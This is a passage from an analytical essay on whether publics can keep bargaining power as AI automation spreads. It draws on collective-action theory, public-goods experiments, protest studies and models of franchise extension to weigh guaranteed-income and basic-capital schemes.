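Researchers could repeat the pension experiment with automation to test whether people demand more protection when they expect AI sooner. They could randomly assign workers to be told that machines might do most jobs in five years or in forty, then ask how much they would pay for a guaranteed income. The forecasts people hear differ by about that much.

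### When distrust is reasonable

Ignoring long-term promises is short-sighted only if the promises are likely to be kept. In Abbink and colleagues' bargaining game, the players who were growing weaker were right to disregard promises that nobody could enforce. In *Does Timing Matter?*, Jacobs and Matthews explain why people might doubt governments' promises for the same reason. Today's officeholders can impose a burden now but have few ways to bind their successors. A fund that builds up over decades becomes more tempting to raid as it grows, and a longer wait gives officeholders more chances to raid it.

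Distrust of this kind is a judgement about risk, and it may well be correct. It would be a bias if people applied it equally to every promise, however well protected. Jacobs and Matthews cite research suggesting that trust in government is largely a general attitude rather than a view of whoever is in office, which makes that mistake plausible. But their own follow-up studies show that Americans pay attention to how a promise is made. They were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment if the money went into a trust fund legally reserved for that purpose. They were also much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the work. These studies show what reassures people, but it is harder to know whether such arrangements would hold once the public has lost its bargaining power.

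Distrust of a ruler is also a reason to doubt that the ruler would help without a promise. Suppose someone thinks the chance that a ruler would support people after automation is 50 per cent with a promise and 20 per cent without one. The promise is unreliable, but it still raises the chance of support by 30 percentage points. Anyone who rejects it because it might fail is comparing it with a guarantee that nobody has offered. Distrust does justify asking for something harder to withdraw, or for money now instead of later.

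Holding out for a better promise is risky because the window may close in the meantime. Suppose a patient person has a δ of 0.97, the window has a 4.5 per cent chance of closing each year, and the ruler has a 5 per cent chance each year of breaking the promise on offer. After its cost, that offer is worth about 7 today. An unbreakable version won a year later would be worth about 61, after allowing for the risk that the window closes first. Even if failing meant paying the cost and getting nothing, holding out would be the better choice as long as the chance of success, if the window stayed open, was above about 24 per cent.

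## Why large groups fail to act against a spread-out, undated threat

Someone who decides to hold out for a better promise still can't win it alone, because rulers give way to large numbers. This creates a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if enough people acted, but each person in a large group does better by leaving the effort to others. The problem can keep a public from acting even when people see their leverage shrinking and care as much about 2050 as about next week.

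### What one more person adds

The economist Mancur Olson set out the problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Consider a guaranteed income that would cover everyone, whether or not they helped to win it. Someone who values it at V, and who would pay a cost c to join the campaign, has a selfish reason to join only if

pV > c

where p is how much their joining raises the chance of success. Suppose ten million people would each gain 300,000 from the guarantee, and the campaign would cost each of them 1,000. Together they would spend 10 billion to gain 3 trillion. But one extra person among ten million might raise the chance of success by one in a million, which is worth 0.30 to somebody being asked for 1,000. If campaigners convinced everyone that the guarantee was worth twice as much, the figure would rise to 0.60.

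Olson concluded that small groups have an advantage, because a member who would receive much of the benefit may be willing to pay for it alone. A few companies that would each save billions from a weaker law can fund lobbyists with little difficulty. The employees of AI companies who called for a slower pace in July 2026 were also few and well placed. Olson thought large groups organise only if they can compel people to contribute or offer members something non-members can't have, such as legal help or insurance.

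*Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes a scheme of this kind, in which a levy would enrol workers automatically and pay into a shared fund. Workers could then spend their share on union membership, training or legal help. Those who did nothing would still contribute, which reverses the usual effect of inertia. IPPR does not give a rate for the levy or estimate how many people would choose a union over a training course.

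Olson's argument predicts less collective action than actually occurs. Millions of people vote, march and strike although each person's participation changes almost nothing. Some enjoy it, some would be ashamed to stay away, and some think it is their duty. For these people the cost c is small or negative, and c often depends on who else takes part.

### Waiting for company

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before they will join. If 100 workers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the worker with a threshold of 0 walks out unprompted, the worker with a threshold of 1 follows, and eventually all 100 are on strike. If the worker with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first worker would walk out and nobody would follow. The two workforces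 are almost identical, and a survey of average militancy would show almost no difference between them.

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the economist Timur Kuran applied the same idea to revolutions. He added that people living under a regime they dislike often pretend to support it, so nobody knows how many others would join a revolt.

Automation could break such a chain by removing the workers who would start it. Suppose the ten workers with the lowest thresholds, 0 to 9, are militant because their jobs are the most exposed, and machines replace them. Of the ninety who remain, even the most willing will act only after ten others have. Nobody acts, although no one's opinion has changed. The ten who lost their jobs could still march, but they could no longer stop production.

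### Translators, drivers and electricians

The same difficulty can arise between whole occupations. Suppose machines will replace translators at the end of this year. There is a 30 per cent chance that they will replace drivers a year later and, if they do, a 30 per cent chance that they will replace electricians a year after that. If any two occupations strike together, the government will have to guarantee an income to everybody who loses work to a machine. The guarantee is worth 300 to a worker who is replaced and nothing to anyone else. Striking costs each worker 120.

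Workers who judge these odds correctly and do not discount the future would value the guarantee as follows.

| Year | Translators | Drivers | Electricians | Who is willing to strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 | 90 | 27 | Translators only |
| 2 | Already replaced | 300 | 90 | Drivers only |
| 3 | Already replaced | Already replaced | 300 | Electricians only |

In year 1 the translators want to strike, but the drivers would give up 120 for something worth 90 to them. If machines go on to replace drivers, the drivers will badly want an ally in year 2. The translators would help, but they will have no work left to withhold, and the electricians will feel as safe as the drivers did a year earlier. There is a 9 per cent chance that machines replace all three occupations, in which case each will have wanted to strike in a different year.

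Nobody in this example misjudged the threat or was impatient, yet a strike in year 1 would have been worthwhile for the workers as a whole. Counting one worker from each occupation, the guarantee was worth 417 in total, and a strike by two of them would have cost 240.

The translators could solve the problem by paying the drivers. Each driver needs a little over 30 to make striking worthwhile, and each translator would be 180 better off after a successful strike. A strike fund covering both occupations would work if the translators paid in while they still had wages. The law can be an obstacle, since both Britain and the United States restrict strikes in support of workers at other employers. American unions have found a partial way round this. After its 2023 strike, the United Auto Workers set its contracts with the three big Detroit carmakers to expire on 30 April 2028 and invited other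 unions to choose the same date, so that they could all lawfully strike at once, each over its own contract.

Two changes to the example reverse its result. If machines threatened all three occupations in the same year, every worker would value the guarantee at 300 and any two occupations would strike. A sudden, general threat is therefore easier to organise against than a staggered one, as long as people have time to organise. If the government instead decided by counting votes, the delay would help, because by the end of year 2 both translators and drivers would want the guarantee, and workers who lose their jobs keep their votes. The harm from staggered displacement depends on whether the public's leverage comes mainly from its work or from elections.

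### Groups that share a loss

Experiments can separate these difficulties. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave €40 to each student in 30 groups of six. Over ten rounds, the students could pay some of it into their group's common account. If the account reached €120, half of the group's starting money, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing everything, and the researchers set that risk at a different level for each third of the groups.

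When the chance of losing everything was 90 per cent, 5 out of 10 groups reached the target and the others narrowly missed it. At 50 per cent, 1 out of 10 reached it, and at 10 per cent none did. The groups facing a 10 per cent risk acted sensibly, since someone who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, compared with €20 for someone who paid a fair share. The failures at 90 per cent are more worrying, because those groups knew the danger, the target and the deadline, and needed only six people to cooperate.

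Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how groups act when nobody knows how much effort is enough. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1 for the group, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost a further sum. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

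When the target was known to be 150 chips and the loss €15, 8 groups out of 10 avoided the loss. The other two failed because one student in each bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. When the target was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all 10 groups avoided it. When the loss was known but the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, 9 groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth still faced a 93 per cent risk. When both were unknown, 7 groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the best of the other three still faced an 80 per cent risk. A spinning wheel decided the outcome for the four groups that still had a chance of avoiding the loss, and all four lost.

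The students who did not know the target cared about the outcome. They proposed an average group total of 166 chips, more than the groups that knew the target did, and pledged nearly 16 each, but then bought fewer than 8 each. They had used their pledges to encourage others to contribute.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the size of the uncertainty about the target and found a sharp break in behavior. They explain it by how much one more expensive chip is worth to its buyer. If the target lies somewhere in a range of 10 chips, each extra chip within that range cuts the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to someone who stands to lose €15. Every chip also pays €0.05, so the chip is worth €1.55, more than its price of €1. If the range is 20 chips, the chip is worth only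 €0.80, less than its price.

| Where the target could lie | Value of one more chip to its buyer (price €1) | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | Up to €15.05 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The six groups that fell short in the 145-to-155 version still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. In the 140-to-160 and 135-to-165 versions, no group had any. Even in the widest range, one more chip was worth €2 to the ten students together, twice its price, so the group as a whole always gained from paying. (The results for the exact target and the widest range match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same groups, which would make the two papers less independent than they look.)

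A public that faces automation is in the same position as the groups that failed. Nobody knows how many strikers or voters it would take to win a lasting guarantee, or when their pressure would stop being enough. People also disagree about how bad life after automation would be, but in these experiments uncertainty about the severity of the outcome did not make groups more likely to fail. Campaigners might achieve more by setting a date and a number. For example, they could ask workers to sign a strike pledge that takes effect only once a stated share of the workforce has signed, so nobody has to strike first.

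The uncertainty in real life is worse than in a game of chance, because nobody knows the odds. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group that knew the contribution target reached it, and cooperation suffered most when players knew neither the target nor the probabilities. Groups did better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute their share.

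Early losses may not make people cooperate more. *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders overloading* reports a test with groups of six, some of which suffered smaller losses before the final one. Those groups reached the target as often as groups without early losses. If the same is true of automation, a first wave of dismissals may not produce the cooperation needed to respond to the next.

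### When the benefit goes to other people

In the earlier example of a slow loss, the people who still have leverage can be bought off within their lifetimes, and the people who get nothing come later. Jennifer Jacquet, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested a version of this in 2013. Groups of six again started with €40 each and needed to collect €120 over ten rounds. The researchers spent the money on an advertising campaign about the climate. Each member of a group that reached the target earned a further €45, while members of a group that fell short had a 90 per cent chance of losing that sum.

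The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) reports that when successful players received the €45 the next day, 7 of 10 groups reached the target, and groups paid in €108 on average. When players had to wait seven weeks, 4 of 10 groups reached it, and the average fell to €83. In the last version, the researchers would spend the bonus on planting oak trees, which would benefit people decades later. None of the 11 groups reached the target, and they paid in €57 on average.

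With ten groups in each version, chance could easily account for the difference between 7 and 4. The oak-tree result is much firmer, but the benefit came decades later and went to other people, and either could explain the result. A player who cared only about money had no reason to contribute, however patient they were, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall was due to discounting.

Even so, many players contributed. In Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*, Jacquet says that one of the oak-tree groups collected €116. She points out that the players were anonymous and could not reward or punish one another, as members of a union or a village can. Hurlstone, Price and colleagues found in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* that people sacrificed more for later generations when prompted to think about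 their legacy. Union members with children in the same trade might need less prompting.

### Staying at home because others will go

In Granovetter's and Kuran's models, people are more likely to protest when they hear that many others will. Olson's argument implies that they are less likely to. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested these competing predictions in Hong Kong, where opponents of the Chinese Communist Party's rule used to march every 1 July.

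A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and how many of the other participants in the study they thought would go. About 17 per cent planned to. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a random two thirds of the students. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. 1,234 students completed every stage.

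Expecting a higher turnout made students less likely to attend. Among students who had guessed below 17 per cent, those shown the figure raised their estimate of the actual turnout by about 4.5 points more than similar students who had not seen it, and their attendance was 2.1 points lower. Among students who had guessed too high, those shown the figure cut their estimates by about 9.5 points, and their attendance was 6.4 points higher.

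These percentages are based on few marchers, since only 37 students, or 3 per cent, went. Among those who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who saw the figure marched, compared with 1 of the 113 who did not. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The study also relied on what students reported. A separate check found that students answered openly about other sensitive matters, such as support for independence, but hid support for violence.

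Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. Students may have seen a large enough march as a shared benefit that others could provide. They believed that a larger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. Going to a small march may also signal one's beliefs more strongly, which would explain why those who went after learning that fewer would come had friends with more extreme views.

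The researchers think people who expect a large crowd are more likely to stay home when a movement is long-running and the government tolerates protest, and more likely to join when a single confrontation will decide whether a dictator falls or the movement is crushed. Strikes probably resemble the second case. An employer can dismiss 5 strikers out of 100 much more easily than 95, so each worker is safer when others strike too. Lobbying, petitions and annual marches for a guaranteed income look more like Hong Kong in 2016, so organisers who boast of growing support might be persuading some of their supporters to stay home.

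Seventeen per cent of the students said they would probably march, but only 3 per cent did. On average, the students had expected 155,000 people to attend, but about 26,000 did. Turnout may have been low partly because a prominent bookseller who was due to lead the march withdrew that morning out of fear for his safety.

Hong Kong's marches had been larger when the threat was specific. In 2003 about 500,000 people marched against a security bill, and the government withdrew it. The 2016 march had broader aims, including denouncing alleged corruption and building support for democratic parties before an election. Much else had changed in thirteen years, so the comparison is only suggestive.

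Taking part once can also become a habit. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) used payments to get randomly chosen Hong Kong students to attend one protest. Those students were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political views had not changed. A small early campaign on automation could therefore be worth running even if it wins nothing, because its participants would be more likely to turn out again.

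### Worry and action over AI

The technology news site Futurism reports a poll in which 71 per cent of Americans surveyed feared that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently". It also cites an estimate by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, that more than 50 million workers wanted union representation in 2025 but could not get it.

About 16.5 million American workers had union representation in 2025, according to Axios. That was the highest number in 16 years, but only 11.2 per cent of the workforce. The share was 36 per cent in education and libraries, 4.4 per cent in computer occupations and 1.1 per cent in finance. Programmers and bank staff do much of the work that current AI systems are best at, so if automation is staggered, they could well be in the same position as the translators. An advocate quoted by Axios says that high wages and corporate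 perks gave such workers an "illusion of protection" that kept them away from unions.

Free-riding explains only part of the gap between the 50 million and the 16.5 million. Employees can lose their jobs for signing a union card, but they risk nothing by saying yes to a pollster. Futurism also blames corporate lobbying and hostile laws, which would hold unions back even if every worker were eager to do their share. The figures for computing and finance predate most of the effect AI may have on those jobs.

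Local campaigns against data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run, have achieved more. Data Center Watch, which tracks these campaigns, counted 142 opposition groups in 24 American states in 2025. It estimated that local opposition had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. The figure for delays is probably less reliable, because projects fall behind schedule for many reasons.

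In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a complex known as Project Blue. Residents had objected to the water and electricity it would use and to the secrecy surrounding it. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents there opposed it.

Olson's theory fits these cases well. The residents who would live with the noise, water use and possibly higher electricity bills number in the thousands, and many already know each other. They know which council will decide and when. One more angry speaker at a meeting of a few hundred people might change a vote, so p is thousands of times larger than in a national campaign.

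The victories in Tucson and Caledonia won nothing for workers whom AI might replace, and residents had not set out to help them. The developer in Tucson pursued the project outside the city with a design that needed much less water, and Microsoft said it would look for another site in the Caledonia area. Towns therefore face their own collective-action problem, because each refusal makes the next town's permission more valuable to the developer, and that town may want the tax revenue.

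Still, automation does not weaken the leverage that comes from the power to refuse planning permission, because AI companies need land, water and electricity however few workers they employ. Towns that bargained together could exchange their consent for a share of the revenue or a guarantee to displaced workers, as Chadefaux's states bargain over the sources of each other's strength. The towns would have to do this before the companies had built most of what they need.

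### What silence can hide

Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991) gives a reason to doubt any conclusion that the public will stay passive. It describes the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe, where regimes that had looked permanent fell within weeks. In a survey it cites, 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5 per cent said they had expected it. People who had kept quiet for decades had not known how many others shared their discontent, so when a few became somewhat more willing to march, more and more people joined them.

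Hong Kong provided another example months after *Protests as Strategic Games* appeared. In June 2019, people protested against a government bill to allow extradition to mainland China. Organisers estimated that nearly two million people marched on a single day, while the police estimated 338,000 at the peak. Nobody could have predicted a turnout that large from a march of 26,000 three years earlier.

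Americans can also mobilise quickly despite their weak unions. Futurism reports that more than 50,000 people in Minnesota walked off the job in a union-led protest after federal agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti. More than 60 local executives then signed a letter asking for an "immediate deescalation of tensions". The protesters could point to two victims, a place and an opponent, all of which are missing when people lose bargaining power gradually.

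Kuran's argument applies less well to AI than to East Germany. East Germans hid their opinions out of fear, whereas most Americans openly tell pollsters that they fear for jobs, so a protest would reveal little about what people think. But people may not know how many others would strike, and a successful strike by a few could still change that.

People's thresholds for joining a protest can also fall too late. East Germans needed only to fill the streets, and their government could not count on Soviet troops to clear them. A public that rises after machines have taken over most production can still fill the streets, but it can no longer stop the economy by striking. The outcome then depends largely on whether the ruler still needs soldiers and police to disperse the protesters and, if so, whether they will obey.

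## Concessions that look permanent and can be withdrawn

A ruler who cannot count on soldiers to clear the streets can offer the crowd something in return for going home. Anything a ruler grants under pressure is a concession, and it is revocable if the ruler can easily withdraw it once the pressure has gone. Much of what a public might win before automation could turn out to be revocable, and the public may not be able to tell in advance.

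### Why a ruler might give away the vote

In the nineteenth century, western European elites extended the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them. Britain did so in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and its taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent by 1927. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that these elites were trying to prevent revolution and could not persuade anyone that a cheaper concession would last.

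Their model has a rich minority, which starts with all the political power, and a poor majority. Each year there is a probability q that the poor can revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys part of the economy. When a revolt is possible, the rich can pay the poor a transfer that year or give them the vote, after which the poor set the taxes every year. The model assumes that nobody can take the vote back. It also leaves out the collective-action problem, because the poor can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who doesn't join the revolt.

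In years when the poor pose no threat, the rich have no reason to pay them and don't. The poor know this, so how much they value a promise of transfers depends on how often they expect to pose a threat.

To illustrate, let output be 100 a year and the discount factor 0.9. The poor earn 30 of the 100. The highest tax the rich can bear without moving their wealth out of the taxman's reach would give the poor another 30. With the vote, the poor would therefore have 60 a year, worth 600 today. A revolution would leave them with 45 a year, worth 450. If the rich promise to pay the full 30 in every year of danger, starting now, the poor can expect

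330 + 270q

The 330 is the present value of their own earnings plus this year's transfer. The 270 is what the same transfer would be worth if they received it in every later year.

| Chance that the threat returns in any given year (q) | Value of the promise to the poor | Enough to prevent a revolt (450)? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 330 | No |
| 10% | 357 | No |
| 30% | 411 | No |
| 44% | 450 | Just |
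| 70% | 519 | Yes |
| 100% | 600 | Yes |

The rich can keep power by paying transfers if the poor can often threaten revolt, but if the threat is rare, the poor reject the promise of transfers and the rich have to give them the vote. When the poor can threaten revolt every year, transfers of 15 a year are enough to prevent it. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that, paradoxically, well-organised poor people are less likely to win the vote. They suggest this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, responded with a welfare state.

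Acemoglu and Robinson posted a correction to this result in 2018, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. In the example, suppose q is 30 per cent and the poor expect to get the vote the next time they are dangerous. A single payment of 30 now, with the vote to follow, is worth about 549 to them, so they would accept it and the rich could delay reform. But if the rich delay every time, the promise is worth only 411 and the poor revolt. When q is between about 7 and 44 per cent, neither always reforming nor always delaying is stable, and the rich might reform in some crises and not in others. Below 7 per cent the original result stands, and a public would enter that range as automation made its threats rare.

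### If the threat never returns

If the public will never be dangerous again, q is zero. The ruler's promise is then worth 330, of which only 30 is new money, so a public that understood its position would accept nothing less than the vote. In the model the vote solves the problem because the rich cannot take it back. If they could, they would have every reason to do so as soon as the threat had gone. Allowing for a yearly chance, z, that the public loses the vote for good, its value falls to

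300 + 30/(0.1 + 0.9z)

This is enough to prevent a revolt only if z is below about 11 per cent.

Acemoglu and Robinson accept that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes difficult once they have the vote and political parties have formed. Their companion paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), has a model in which the rich can stage coups. Argentina's history shows why the model needed to include them. Universal male suffrage took effect there in 1912, and coups overthrew democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

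A coup in that model disrupts the economy and costs everyone part of a year's income. The rich in the example earn 70 a year before tax. If a coup cost them half of that, they would lose 35 once and never pay the tax again. A permanent tax of 3.5 a year has the same present value, so a public that wanted to avoid a coup could take at most 3.5 a year instead of 30. Real coups often fail, and the rich are rarely united, so a real public could probably take more. But the disruption comes largely from people who refuse to work or obey. If machines kept production going during a coup, its cost to the rich would fall towards zero, and so would the tax that the public could safely collect.

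Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that handing over assets might make democracy safer if the transfer is hard to reverse. Their examples are land reform and schooling that raises what poor people can earn. Automation would weaken the effect of schooling, since an education is worth less in the labour market when machines can do the work. They also warn that the prospect of radical reform can provoke a coup before the reform is complete, citing Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973.

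### Did threats win the vote?

A country's own riots are poor evidence of whether unrest leads to reform, because whatever causes the riots may also cause the reform. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2011) uses revolutions in other countries instead. A revolution in Paris may make a king elsewhere fear one at home, but politics in his country did not cause the revolution in Paris. Denmark's king, for example, offered a liberal constitution on 21 March 1848, days after fighting in Vienna and Berlin.

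Aidt and Jensen studied 12 western European countries between 1820 and 1938. They found that one more revolutionary event abroad raised the share of the population entitled to vote by just under 2 percentage points at first and by about 33 points in the long run. They measured this share among men until women got the vote. One more event also raised the odds of a major reform that year by 108 per cent, which would take a 4 per cent chance to about 8 per cent. A later summary by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, puts the rise in the odds at 75 per cent for neighbouring countries.

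Reforms clustered in 1848 and after the First World War, so a change of mood across Europe could have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. When Aidt and Jensen allow for shocks common to all countries in a year, the estimated link between revolutions and reform shrinks somewhat but remains clearly positive. They also find that distant revolutions mattered less than nearby ones, which a general change of mood would not explain.

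Toke Aidt and Raphael Franck studied the Reform Act of 1832 using the Swing riots, which broke out between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. Constituencies near the riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. To separate the effect of the riots from other local causes, they used the way the unrest spread along the road network. Aidt and colleagues report that without the riots the two reform-friendly parties would not have won a majority in the House of Commons, and that reform would most likely have stopped.

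This supports the idea that fear produces reform, but it doesn't fit the rest of the model well. Acemoglu and Robinson note that giving the vote to only some of the poor doesn't commit the rich to anything unless the poor become the majority of voters. The 1832 act left out the farm labourers who had rioted, so it could not have guaranteed them anything.

Aidt and colleagues found a similar effect of unrest in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, estimating that droughts, by causing riots, raised the chance of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. They also quote an opponent, the economist Roger Congleton, who points out that countries adopted liberal reforms through existing constitutional procedures and that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform. The second point is consistent with the theory, since a demonstration need not be a credible threat. But that makes the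 theory hard to refute unless someone measures the threat separately, as Aidt and Jensen tried to do.

The most direct test of the paradox about well-organised groups comes from Russia. In 1864 Tsar Alexander II created the zemstva, elected local assemblies that could levy taxes to fund schools and healthcare. The law fixed how many seats peasants had in each district. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017) compared the number of peasant seats in 365 districts with records of peasant unrest there from 1851 to 1863.

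Districts with more unrest gave peasants fewer seats. In a plain comparison, the peasants' share was only about one percentage point lower in a fairly restless district (the 75th percentile for unrest) than in a fairly quiet one (the 25th), against an average share of 41 per cent. But police records and chronicles miss many disturbances, and such errors make a relationship look weaker than it is. Dower and colleagues therefore used only the variation in unrest that came from the earlier extent of serfdom. By this estimate, the same increase in unrest cut the peasants' share from 48.3 to 38.5 per cent. The larger figure depends on the assumption that serfdom affected the seats only through unrest. A second estimate, based on religious divisions instead of serfdom, was similar but less precise.

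The Russian result is compatible with Aidt and Jensen's. A sudden alarm can win the vote from rulers who do not expect it to recur, while a group that is always restless can be bought off year by year. Yet Dower and colleagues found evidence against this explanation of their own result. If seats in the local assembly, the zemstvo, made redistribution credible, unrest should have won peasants more in districts without one, because rulers there could only pay them off directly. Dower and colleagues measured redistribution by the number of new rural schools between 1860 and 1880. Among districts without a zemstvo, those with more unrest got fewer new schools, and the relationship was more negative than in districts that had one.

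A simpler explanation is that officials did not want to give power to people they feared. In the turbulent district of Solikamsk, they allotted the gentry more seats than there were eligible nobles to fill them. If that is why restless peasants got less representation, a ruler may respond to a permanent threat by excluding the people who pose it, and the public should not count on transfers either.

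None of these studies shows whether the vote survives when the threat is gone. Aidt and Jensen excluded the fascist and Nazi years in Italy, Germany and Austria, when rulers took away the vote's power. Britain never reversed its reforms, but its rulers still needed miners, soldiers and factory workers throughout that period.

### Ten years of kept promises

A public might judge a promise by its record. Suppose a ruler has paid a guaranteed income for ten years without missing a payment. The public was unsure at the start whether the ruler was sincere and would pay even a powerless public, or was calculating and would pay only under pressure. It thought the two equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the chance that the ruler is sincere after ten kept years as

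pS / [pS + (1 − p)C]

In this calculation, p is the chance the public initially gave that the ruler was sincere, S is the chance that a sincere ruler would have paid for all ten years, and C is the chance that a calculating ruler would have done so. If the public could have called a damaging strike at any time in those years, a calculating ruler would have paid too. S and C would both be 1, and the chance that the ruler is sincere would still be 50 per cent.

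The public can learn more from the record if a calculating ruler would sometimes have been tempted to stop paying. The table is based on the assumption that a sincere ruler always pays.

| Yearly chance that a calculating ruler would have stopped paying | Chance that it would have paid for ten years | Chance that the ruler is sincere, given ten kept years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
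| 1% | 90% | 53% |
| 10% | 35% | 74% |
| 30% | 3% | 97% |

People overestimate a ruler's sincerity when they read the record of past concessions as though the ruler had been free to stop making them. Suppose the ruler promises to pay 48 a year from the start of full automation, which is worth 480 at that point. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the ruler is sincere values the promise at 240 and would give up as much as 240 more to make it certain. Someone who has wrongly raised that estimate to 74 per cent values the promise at about 356 and would give up only 124 more. If a binding guarantee costs 200, only the first person buys it.

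The useful evidence on whether concessions will last comes from times when the ruler could have safely withdrawn them, such as a deep recession in which nobody dared to strike, and from how the ruler treats groups that have never had any leverage. Trammell and Ho's observation that rich countries support the destitute and the disabled is better used as evidence of this second kind than as proof that support will last. These groups are small and cost little to support, though, and many of their relatives vote.

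A promise that a ruler breaks while the public is still strong is much better evidence than one the ruler keeps. A calculating ruler would normally wait until the public was weaker, so an early breach suggests either that the ruler never feared the public much or that something else made the promise too hard to keep.

### What happens to the organisation

Accepting a concession can also weaken whatever forced the ruler to grant it. Members of a union or a campaign give time and money because they want something. Once they and everyone else have it, they have less reason to keep contributing. Olson's argument applies more strongly to defending a benefit than to winning it, because people defending a benefit have no victory in sight and nothing seems wrong.

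The ruler can plan for this. In year 30 of the earlier example of a slow loss, the public has a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight, and buying it off for the rest of its decline costs the ruler 240 in present value. If the public's organisation would wither after five years of peace, the ruler could make the first five payments, worth about 122 together, and then stop. The ruler would save almost half the cost without refusing a demand. A public that expected this would ask for the money up front, or for part of each payment to go into a strike fund that the ruler did not control. The British miners accepted investment and a planned future for their industry under the Plan for Coal of 1974, and their case tests how much such a promise is worth.

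Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers might avoid small concessions because protesters may take them as a sign of weakness and demand more, leaving the ruler to choose between repression and full democracy. This holds only while protesters can return with a larger demand. If the public stops protesting after the first concession, small concessions are safe for the ruler.

### What it takes to withdraw each arrangement

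Ranking redistribution schemes by how hard they are to withdraw gives nearly the same order as Trammell and Ho's ranking by control over capital.

| Arrangement | What a ruler or owner would have to do to end it |
| --- | --- |
| Philanthropic giving | Stop giving |
| Universal basic income (regular cash for everyone) | Pass a budget without it, or let prices outrun it |
| Sovereign wealth fund (the state owns shares and pays out the income) | Change the payout rule, or spend the fund on something else |
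| Universal basic capital (citizens own the shares) | Cancel, tax or dilute holdings in millions of names |
| Basic capital with kill switches (owners can shut down their machines) | Disable the switches or seize the machines before the owners react |

The two rankings differ most on the sovereign wealth fund. The fund gives citizens more control than a basic income because the state can vote as a shareholder as well as make laws. It also keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad, whereas a basic income depends on the state's power to tax firms that do business in its territory. But it does not protect citizens against their own government, which holds all the shares in one place. A government might be able to stop the payments about as easily as it could end a basic income, and it would gain a large sum of money.

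Shares in citizens' own names are harder to take because a government that cancelled them would frighten every other shareholder, including the large ones. This gives citizens less protection against quieter methods. A government could put a special tax on small holdings, and a company could issue new shares to its larger owners at a low price or give citizens shares without votes. Citizens might also sell their shares. Trammell and Ho mention limits on selling, and say that governments might similarly restrict borrowing against future basic-income payments, as the United States already does with state pensions.

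People could in principle turn a basic income into capital by buying shares, or even a family farm that they would control directly. But Trammell and Ho point out that people would also be free to rely on the next payment and buy nothing. They raise the possibility that many would save too little, perhaps because people today are used to being able to live by working and to trust the state. If ten years of regular payments had raised people's confidence, those who most needed capital would see the least reason to buy it. Trammell and Ho list the risk of saving too little among the possible arguments for handing out capital directly, without settling how much weight it deserves. Another is that concentrated ownership might let the richest dominate politics, so that each person's holding helps to protect other people.

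Kill switches held by citizens would be the hardest concession to withdraw, but a ruler might not need to withdraw them. Suppose citizens could shut down a fifth of all machinery. If that fifth stayed the same size while the rest grew by 10 per cent a year, it would be under 4 per cent of the total after twenty years, so the switches would have to cover new machines too. Trammell and Ho warn that building such devices badly into critical infrastructure would create immense risks.

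### Promises made so far

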